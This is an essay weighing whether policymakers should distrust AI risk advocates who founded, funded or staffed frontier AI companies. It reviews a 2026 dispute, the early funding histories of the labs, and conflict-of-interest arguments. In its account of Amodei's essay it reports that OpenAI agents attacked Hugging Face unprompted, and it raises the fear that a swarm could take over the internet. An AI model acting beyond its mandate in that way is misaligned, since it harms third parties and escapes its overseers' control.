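# Should policymakers distrust AI risk advocates who helped create the AI race?

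## What the argument says and whom it concerns

Many people who warn governments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe also founded, funded or worked for the companies that build it. Critics on the left and the right conclude that policymakers should distrust these advocates. Some mean that the warnings are false. Others mean that the advocates' advice deserves less weight, or that they should have no official role in writing the rules.

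AI risk advocates are people who urge governments to act against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They may be company heads, scientists, employees, funders or campaigners, and many have never worked in the industry. The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable AI systems first. The frontier AI companies lead it by training the most capable general models: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under Sam Altman; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; and Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, now competes with them through his company xAI.

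Critics who blame risk advocates for the race often have effective altruism (EA) in mind, because some of its members took jobs at frontier AI companies and some of its donors invested in them. EA is a movement that directs money and careers to the causes its members judge most beneficial, and AI risk has become one of the largest of these causes. Many risk advocates, however, have nothing to do with EA.

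### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In a post included in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

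Four days later Anthropic's chief executive joined in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in AI capabilities and gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

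- Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

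Altman and Musk quickly agreed, as The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* recounts.

On Sunday 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people pushing the frontier to know the ins and outs of the technology. He added that the companies had no consensus on what the guardrails should be, as Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He was fine with the companies slowing down if they wanted to, but he opposed a moratorium because he said China would pull ahead. TheWrap reported the exchange in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

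President Trump was blunter, writing on Truth Social on Monday that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes the post at length. Trump also attacked Amodei by name as someone "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to Edelson (2026) in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*. Johnson then gave reporters a milder reading, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

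Vice President JD Vance took a different line the same week. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told the companies, adding that they should not come to the government asking for regulation. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that Vance called their requests a "Trojan horse". The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* prints his remarks at length, and in them he also said that everybody he knew thought Amodei was sincere and not after regulatory capture, which means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the firms they are meant to restrain. Amodei writes in his essay that his earlier support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture and "hype".

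Speaker Johnson had not changed his position by the end of the month. On 29 September, hours before he was to meet Trump and AI leaders at the White House, he said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*).

### The argument in premises

The critics made their case in fragments, in posts and interviews. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Some AI risk advocates helped to start or speed up the AI race.
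2. Some of them have a present stake, usually financial, in what governments do about AI.
3. If a person helped to create a danger, that is a reason to doubt their judgement or their motives when they advise on it.
4. If a person has a stake in a decision, that is a reason to doubt their advice on it.
5. Policymakers should rely less on advice that they have reason to doubt.
6. Therefore policymakers should distrust these advocates when they advise on AI.

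The first two premises are factual claims about individuals. They are true of Amodei but not of a campaigner who has never worked on an AI model or owned shares in an AI company, so the argument cannot cover "AI risk advocates" as a class. People who dismiss "the doomers" as a group tend to overlook this.

The claim that somebody "helped" to start the race also implies something about what would have happened if that person had not acted. If other people would have built the same systems at about the same time, a founder made little difference to the race, and it is hard to hold him responsible for much of it. His decision to join may still count against his judgement, though, if he believed at the time that the technology could kill everyone. Critics who cite an advocate's past don't always make clear whether they are holding him responsible for the race or questioning his judgement.

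Melat Kiros, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Colorado, stated nearly the whole argument in a post that Common Dreams reported. She wrote that we "cannot expect the very people who got us into this mess" to regulate their way out of it. Vance's Frankenstein line sounds similar, but his point was about duty. He said that whoever makes the dangerous thing should stop making it and give other companies the tools to defend themselves. He was not questioning Amodei's reliability, and had just relayed that Amodei was honest. Someone can fully accept Vance's point and still believe the whole warning, since the demand to stop makes most sense if the warning is true.

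### What "distrust" might mean

The conclusion of the argument contains a vague word, and three different claims shelter under it.

Trump claimed that the warning is false, but the premises cannot establish this because none of them is about AI. A senator who gave Amodei's word no weight would be left with the evidence she had before he spoke, and she would still have to explain the attack on Hugging Face. To conclude that the warning is a "hoax", she would need evidence about what AI systems can and cannot do.

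Trump did offer a different kind of reason. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is fair, but such a risk is usually a reason to believe the speaker. Lawyers call a claim that would harm the speaker if people believed it a statement against interest, and they usually treat the potential harm as evidence that the claim is sincere. Trump treated it as a reason for suspicion. The conservative magazine National Review was also suspicious, but it made the opposite assumption. In an editorial excerpted by The Week, it argued that Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government were to entrench their companies as "virtual utilities". Strict regulation might ruin or protect the leading companies, depending on the rules, so a critic has to decide which outcome to assume before using motive to explain why their leaders support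 it.

National Review's conclusion was weaker than Trump's. "Color us skeptical," its editors wrote, while allowing that the executives might know of troubling developments they had not revealed. This is discounting, which means giving a claim or a piece of advice less weight because of who gives it. Discounting comes in degrees, and other evidence can make up for the lost weight. The Financial Times, in an editorial in the same roundup, drew the opposite lesson from the same executives. Its editors thought the world should listen when people who have been competing at full speed say it is time to back off.

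The remaining claim is that the speaker should hold no advisory post, or should have no part in writing the rules. Someone can accept this claim and still believe what the speaker says. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's lawsuit, and nobody infers that her view of the law is wrong. Governments can likewise use recusal (stepping aside) or divestment (selling the shares) for advisers with a stake, without finding that the adviser is mistaken.

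In practice, people accept some of the three claims without the others. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". In the same statement, which Truthout quotes more fully than other outlets, Greer urged people to take the technology's dangers seriously and called for strict regulation, with advice from independent experts and affected communities. So Greer accepts the danger but doesn't want the executives to write the rules. Johnson took nearly the opposite position. He told Americans not to panic, and he wanted the executives to meet with Trump and members of Congress to work out the right balance.

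### Diagnosis and prescription

Greer's position is consistent because a warning usually combines a diagnosis (that a danger exists) with a prescription (that a given policy is the right response). A doctor with shares in a drug company may be right about the illness and still give poor advice about whether to take the company's drug.

The diagnosis in Amodei's essay is that AI is speeding up its own development and that a stronger swarm could do catastrophic damage. The essay also prescribes embedded evaluators and coordinated limits, and the details of these matter a great deal to Anthropic's business. A limit on the pace of progress could lock in the companies' current ranking, and an expensive safety standard could shut out start-ups while Anthropic meets it easily. A policymaker could accept the whole diagnosis and still have someone outside Anthropic check every clause of the prescription.

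Vance seems to have done roughly this. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, notes that he was willing to consider that the risk might be real, which set him apart from Trump. He rejected the remedy, which he described as a one-world governance structure for AI. That description is loose, since only the last of Amodei's steps is global, and Amodei expressed doubts about verifying it. Some critics on the left also misdescribed the remedy. Truthout reported that the companies calling for a slowdown wanted self-regulation rather than government oversight, but Amodei had asked governments to impose embedded evaluators on his competitors. His motives for asking may be suspect, but that is a separate objection.

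### Record and conflict of interest

Critics who distrust a risk advocate usually cite the person's record or a conflict of interest, and often fail to distinguish the two. The record is what the person did in the past, here mainly their part in starting or speeding up the AI race. A conflict of interest is a present stake, usually financial, that could sway their advice. Only the conflict can end. Amodei could in principle remove his by resigning and selling everything he owns in AI, but he would still have co-founded Anthropic.

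Since a person can have either without the other, there are four possibilities:

| | Has a present stake in AI | Has no present stake in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Helped create the race** | Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Jacob Coxon, who still holds OpenAI equity | A former frontier researcher who has sold all AI holdings |
| **Did not help create the race** | A recent investor in AI companies | A civil society lawyer who owns no AI shares |

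Amodei is the easy case. Whatever the size of his shareholding, a chief executive has a stake in the rules for his own company.

Coxon's case is less obvious. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, first reported that he gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned. He had been there for four months, and employees' stock starts to vest after six. He told her that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes, so he still has a stake in the industry. That stake could bias him in either direction. He publicly accused OpenAI of recklessness, and if governments responded by slowing the company down, his shares would probably lose value. They might gain value if alarming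 talk makes investors keener, as some critics believe.

Geoffrey Hinton belongs in the top right cell only if he holds no stake in Google or any other AI company. He otherwise seems to fit, since his research on neural networks underlies today's systems and he has warned about AI ever since he left Google in 2023. But people who leave a company often keep its shares, so his resignation alone does not show that he has no stake. The same caution applies to Greer, who would otherwise be placed beside the civil society lawyer.

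The tests also apply to people who play down the danger. The New Republic reported that Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 list millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and other companies with AI projects. He therefore has a stake, but whether he has a record depends on how broadly one defines helping. He founded no AI company, but days into his second term he unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion venture to support AI development with backing from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. If helping includes speeding up the race, he probably belongs in the top row, next to Amodei.

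An adviser who has no financial stake in AI and never helped build it can also be biased by a settled view, a conviction formed before being asked for advice. A lawyer who has fought technology companies for twenty years may have one, as may an economist who has always opposed regulation or an effective altruist who chose a career in the belief that AI is the greatest danger of the century. A settled view is harder to deal with than a shareholding because the adviser can't sell it and because outsiders may be unable to tell it from expertise.

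## The case that risk advocates helped start the race

Critics such as Kiros assumed that risk advocates had helped create the AI race. Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) had tried to show this in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, more than a year and a half before the dispute of September 2026. He studies industrial economics and has known the movement for a long time. In 2013 he asked two of its leaders why they expected their campaign to help, since it might well inspire people to build the AI they feared.

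He criticizes only those risk advocates who expect AI to wipe out humanity, especially the effective altruists and the Rationalists. The Rationalist community formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

According to Landau-Taylor, AI risk advocates spent years spreading the belief that a machine far smarter than any human was achievable and would be supremely powerful. They meant this as a warning, but it convinced technology entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future. The entrepreneurs founded companies to build it, and the advocates supplied money and researchers. Now the advocates are taking the same message to governments. Landau-Taylor expects the same result, because in his view the United States has responded to every powerful new technology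 of the past hundred years by driving research for military purposes. If the government comes to believe that AI is too dangerous for private companies, he thinks it will take over the work and hire the same researchers.

He does not believe that superintelligence is coming soon, and he calls AI a beneficial technology, so he does not object to the speed-up himself. He argues that the advocates failed by their own standards because they helped to cause what they wanted to prevent.

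### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Landau-Taylor writes that the company relied on the Rationalists for its early funding. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to the Singularity Institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at one of the institute's events.

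The philosopher Émile Torres gives more detail in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky co-founded. Afterwards Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion and asked him for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to both movements, invested the following year.

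Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree on the essentials and support a financial link, in that people around Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to a rich man. They are much weaker evidence that a warning persuaded anyone to build AI. Legg had been writing on one of Yudkowsky's mailing lists years before DeepMind existed, and that list described its topics as including "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when an AI begins to redesign itself. So it was hardly a safety campaign that drew Legg into AI, and the people around Yudkowsky were not simply campaigning for safety at that time.

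The phrase "relied on the Rationalists" is also imprecise. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, but that doesn't make him a Rationalist, let alone someone who expected AI to kill everybody. The description does fit Tallinn, who invested in a company that was trying to build AGI after Yudkowsky's writing had convinced him that it could threaten human survival.

### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI's early history is much better documented, because Musk's lawsuit against Altman made many of the founders' emails public and OpenAI published others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Google already owned DeepMind, and he thought that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google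 to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

A month later he added that safety should be a "first-class requirement". In a message that November, which OpenAI itself later published, he said he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

Landau-Taylor describes founders who learned from the warnings how powerful AI could be and made that power their goal. These emails support his argument, except that Altman seems to have accepted the danger too, and concluded that he should build powerful AI before somebody worse did. Musk reasoned similarly. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Colleagues recalled his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history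 of mistrust*. People who believe that whoever builds the first superintelligence will rule the world have a strong reason to enter the race, and fear makes that reason stronger.

It is harder to say who gave them the belief. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's arguments explicitly inspired OpenAI's founders, but nobody mentions Yudkowsky in the compiled emails from May 2015 to September 2016. The founders' link to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is well documented. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the best-known one on the danger. According to a commenter on a second copy of the emails, *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, both Musk and Altman read it and met Bostrom in 2015.

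The best evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is a 2023 Twitter post by Altman, which Torres quotes. Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in it, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Torres concedes that Altman was partly trolling, and Altman had an obvious motive to embarrass a fierce critic by giving him credit for OpenAI. Still, unlike Landau-Taylor, Altman was there when OpenAI was founded. I accept that Yudkowsky had some influence, but not that he did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

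Landau-Taylor also traces OpenAI to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he calls "Open Philanthropy-funded". Tallinn co-founded FLI in 2014, so the conference does link OpenAI to the advocates, but Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, had only a small part in it. Open Philanthropy (2017) writes in its grant review that it gave FLI $1,186,000 towards research projects, which FLI selected after a call for proposals in 2015. The grant was for research on making AI robust and beneficial, so it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for the conference.

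Some advocates objected to OpenAI from the start. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly might "increase the risk to the world". The correspondent linked to an essay by Scott Alexander, a prominent Rationalist blogger, which also appears as the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*. Alexander argued that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, but is dangerous if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it.

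Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, replied within the hour that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, if only for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", and the email discussion ended there.

### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Critics often say that effective altruists funded the race with this grant, but Open Philanthropy gave a different rationale in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, because it wanted influence over one of the few organisations that might build transformative AI.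 It also said that general support for OpenAI was likely to be beneficial on its own, so it can't claim that it saw the money only as a regrettable cost of getting a board seat.

Open Philanthropy's grant was large, though it did not start OpenAI, which was already more than a year old. Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and its other donors gave over $90 million, according to company figures in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). If the other donors' total includes Open Philanthropy's money, the grant was around a fifth of all donations. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) reports an October 2017 grant of $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, which worked only on AI risk.

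OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the bigger proposal. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was candid about these ties, but a funder is less likely to be told that a grant is a mistake when its advisers work for the grantee and live with the funder's director.

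Within weeks of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, Benjamin Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a credible rival to DeepMind would make both companies hurry, since each would fear that the other might build advanced AI first and skimp on safety. Some readers replied that Google Brain, Facebook and Chinese laboratories were already competing. In a companion piece, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Hoffman wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement from people whose concern for safety nobody doubted.

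Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, when his wife helped to found Anthropic, and Helen Toner, a former employee of his, took it over. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and she then left the board. Landau-Taylor calls this the doomers' failed attempt to eject him, although the directors' stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Whatever the directors' motive, the advocates lost their influence on the board the first time it was seriously tested.

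### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders were already insiders in the AI risk movement. When Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start the company, Landau-Taylor writes, they justified the move with the Rationalists' ideas about alignment. Tallinn led the first funding round of $124 million and put in $25 million himself, according to Torres. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, later put in $500 million. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud.

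This is the strongest step in the argument. People who feared AI started a frontier AI company with money from others who feared it, giving OpenAI another serious competitor. The founders argue that a careful company at the frontier can improve how the others behave. They may be right, but in arguing this they concede that they joined the race on purpose.

Landau-Taylor exaggerates when he says that the household of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei "controls" Anthropic, since she is one of seven founders and her brother runs the company. Landau-Taylor also credits Karnofsky with overseeing approximately all the funding of all effective altruist organisations, which is hard to reconcile with his describing Bankman-Fried as a major donor. The advocates' money mattered most at the beginning. Torres notes that by 2024 Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic and Microsoft had put $13 billion into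 OpenAI.

### Researchers and what they built

Landau-Taylor's remaining charge is that effective altruism helped AI companies recruit. From 2015, he writes, the movement's leaders invited the heads of these companies to speak and recruit at EA Global conferences. They did this openly until 2022, when leading advocates began to criticise the companies in public, and the practice has not fully stopped. He claims that a "substantial fraction" of the top talent came this way, but he gives no figures and the claim is difficult to check. The general picture is not in dispute, though. Torres quotes a New York Times report that all the major AI companies contained some trace of effective altruism's influence and that many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists.

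He doesn't go into what these researchers built, which is a pity, because it is probably the best evidence for his case.

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train an AI to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify. A person watched two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picked the better one. From many such choices, a second model learned to give each clip a score, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

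e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B)).

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The AI then practised on its own to earn high scores. With about 900 human judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody had managed to describe in code.

Christiano worked on training AI on human feedback as a safety problem, since an AI that learns what people want is less likely to pursue something else. But an AI that does what people want is also a good product. Earlier language models continued whatever text they were given and often ignored the request in it. OpenAI applied the 2017 method to them and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

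The other contribution was a way to predict how much models improve with size. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models and recorded each one's loss, or how badly it predicts the next word. Loss fell smoothly as models grew, roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Doubling the size therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, provided that data and computing power keep up. Because the trend was so regular, a company could now estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it.

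OpenAI made the bet within months with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could translate, answer questions and write passable prose after seeing a few examples. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 from 2020 and later built ChatGPT from its successors. Tom Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei was the last author. Both later co-founded Anthropic, as did Kaplan and McCandlish. Karnofsky mentioned on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that his wife and brother-in-law had worked on GPT-3.

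Safety-minded researchers did excellent work that was useful to companies that wanted to sell AI, and this didn't require any campaign to backfire. How much sooner products arrived because of their work depends on who else would have found the same methods, and when.

### The forecast about governments

Landau-Taylor's prediction about the state is the weakest part of his argument. Advocates have turned towards government. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported that Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up a policy research centre at Georgetown University, its largest AI grant at the time. But his own example of a campaign that backfired is evidence against his prediction. He blames environmentalists for turning public policy against nuclear power and so causing the construction of coal plants, yet those activists did get governments to hold back a powerful technology.

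The events of September 2026 don't fit his mechanism well either. Trump promoted the Stargate venture and called the warning a hoax, so his enthusiasm for AI can hardly come from believing it. A weaker version of the mechanism may still be right. Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium because China would pull ahead. Politicians can accept the advocates' idea that AI will decide who holds power while ignoring their warnings about losing control of it, whereas OpenAI's founders worried about both.

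### Torres's version

Torres tells much of the same history as Landau-Taylor, but where Landau-Taylor sees a warning that reached the wrong people, Torres traces both the warning and the race to one ideology. In Torres's account, rationalists and effective altruists expect AGI either to destroy humanity or to bring a utopia with no disease, ageing or scarcity. Many also believe that somebody will build it eventually and that they are cleverer and more rational than most people, so they can easily conclude that they should build it themselves.

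This explains some things that Landau-Taylor's account doesn't, such as why Tallinn kept investing, or why Legg could call AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" a year after co-founding DeepMind. It also closely matches Altman's May 2015 email. Torres also reaches a harsher policy conclusion, that governments should stop listening to the people responsible and to their movements. Torres compares the advocates to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain.

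Torres counts doomers too broadly, including Musk, Altman, Legg and Amodei because each has said that AGI could be catastrophic. If every founder who admits the danger is a doomer, it is unsurprising that doomers founded the companies. Musk signed FLI's call for a six-month pause in early 2023 and announced xAI four months later, but that may be better evidence about Musk than about effective altruism. Torres's judgment of whole movements also covers Alexander and Hoffman, who argued against OpenAI's approach when doing so might have made a difference.

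### What the advocates concede

Landau-Taylor says that leading doomers have since expressed regret for their part in launching the companies, but he names none of them. He also says that in 2013 he questioned two leaders, one of them the head of MIRI, and both agreed that their campaign might plausibly speed up AI and make things worse. By his account, neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk. His account of 2013 relies on his memory of a private conversation, and he has an interest in having been right.

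Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. Christiano, by contrast, stood by his reasons for developing training from human feedback in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), and rejected the arguments that it had done more harm than good.

Karnofsky made a similar argument about the grant in his podcast interview. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He also said he was less keen than most newcomers on picking a favourite company and helping it race ahead. He has since joined Anthropic, as Robert Wiblin notes in introducing a later interview with him.

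### From the record to policy

*Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a post on the Rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that everyone involved in recommending the 2017 grant should be kept away from decisions about AI safety. Fowler, himself part of that community, wrote that OpenAI was neglecting safety and that this was predictable, because people rarely turn down huge profits and power.

A bad result does not prove bad judgement, so Fowler had to show that the grant was obviously wrong when Open Philanthropy made it. The replies focused on this weakness in the argument. One commenter thought the grant had probably done more harm than good but still considered it to have been a great bet at the time. Another said the best proof that the harm was predictable would be people who had predicted it.

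The letter to Musk and Hoffman's posts show that some people did foresee the danger, though imperfectly. The letter was about openness, which OpenAI later abandoned, and Hoffman thought OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. He also wrote just after Open Philanthropy had made the grant, too late to prevent it. But he described the race between companies quite well, and by Landau-Taylor's account leading Rationalists had known the argument since at least 2013. Open Philanthropy's published reasoning for the grant does not address the danger of such a race, which was a serious omission for a funder whose purpose was to reduce AI risk.

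So policymakers have a fair reason to be wary when the people who made these decisions propose another intervention. They should be especially wary of proposals that could repeat the same type of mistake. Open Philanthropy believed that a seat on OpenAI's board would let it steer the company, but commercial pressure proved stronger. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company rests partly on a similar hope that access will bring influence. Before adopting it, policymakers should ask what the evaluators could do if a company ignored them, who could remove them, and whether they would be free to speak in public.

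The same record gives much less reason to doubt the advocates' diagnosis of the risk. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization". Few people outside the field would have said that about a small non-profit, and the prediction has held up far better than the plan for the board seat. The charge that the advocates made things worse also depends on AI being dangerous, so a critic who believes it poses no serious danger can call them incompetent at reaching their own goals but can't blame them for endangering anyone.

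## The case that the people warning about AI gain from being believed

Other critics care less about who started the AI race than about who profits from the warnings today. Their objection would apply even to someone who had no part in starting the race but recently bought shares in an AI company.

This case is strongest when it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Vance thought Amodei was sincere, but that doesn't answer the objection, because sincere people still find an argument more convincing when it suits them, and companies tend to promote people whose convictions suit the business. Outsiders can't easily correct for this bias, because the frontier AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and choose what to publish.

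Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Amodei and his six co-founders owned about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at that price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports, which comes to about $1.9 billion at $83 each.

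It is less clear what this stake would lead them to say. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. To meet those commitments, it needs demand for AI to keep growing, so a real slowdown could ruin it unless the rules also kept its rivals behind.

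Critics have suggested four ways that warnings about AI could benefit the people who give them. The warnings could advertise the product, distract from the harm that AI already does, bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or win positions and money for the advocates' allies. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some of them conflict. For instance, a company that wants strict rules to keep out start-ups would gain little from a distraction that prevents regulation.

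### Warnings as advertising

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing." The non-profit Center for AI Safety had just published a one-sentence statement, signed by many people who build AI, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Calo thought most of them were genuinely worried. But he argued that people who believe a technology could end humanity will also believe it is powerful, so businesses will fear being left behind and governments will fear that China will get there first. In an editorial excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, *Nature* similarly wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment.

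Calo offered this as a possible motive and gave no sales or investment figures. If he is right, executives who sell AI without sharing the fear should welcome the warnings, but two of them apparently think fear is bad for business. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have been trying to spread a more positive message because the public is turning against AI.

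Anthropic's listing doesn't show whether the company gains from warning about AI. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) notes that the prospectus warned AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In early October, three weeks after Amodei's essay, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. A month later, some were considering $1.1 trillion. In between, the company had briefed them on its finances and technology shares had fallen sharply, so nobody can tell from these valuations whether the warnings helped or hurt. The theory that warnings serve as advertising may fit 2023 better, when AI companies still had to persuade people that chatbots mattered.

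### Warnings as a distraction

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) opens *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* with that meeting as a contrast to the AI industry. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, and he argues that AI executives talk about much bigger harm in the future instead of denying harm.

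His evidence is mainly a sequence of events. Before 2023, American and European policy documents on AI dealt with problems such as discrimination but never mentioned the collapse of society. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, technology leaders published open letters about losing control of civilisation. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated their language and praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

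Calo gives a financial reason for the same behaviour. Companies would have to spend real money to fix biased systems, surveillance and energy use, whereas he expected "mitigating the risk of extinction" to require some white papers and workshops. Amba Kak, the director of AI Now, objected to the letters for a different reason. She said in the *Nature* editorial that they define who counts as an expert in a way that excludes the people AI already harms.

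The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that ChatGPT startled both politicians and scientists. He also attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit published it, and hundreds of academics and others signed it. To show that the warnings were a distraction, he would need evidence that companies warned of extinction while fighting rules on present harms, and that officials dropped those rules because of the warnings. He is probably right about the effect on some politicians, but he gives no evidence of a plan, and he concedes that a secret meeting of chief executives is unlikely.

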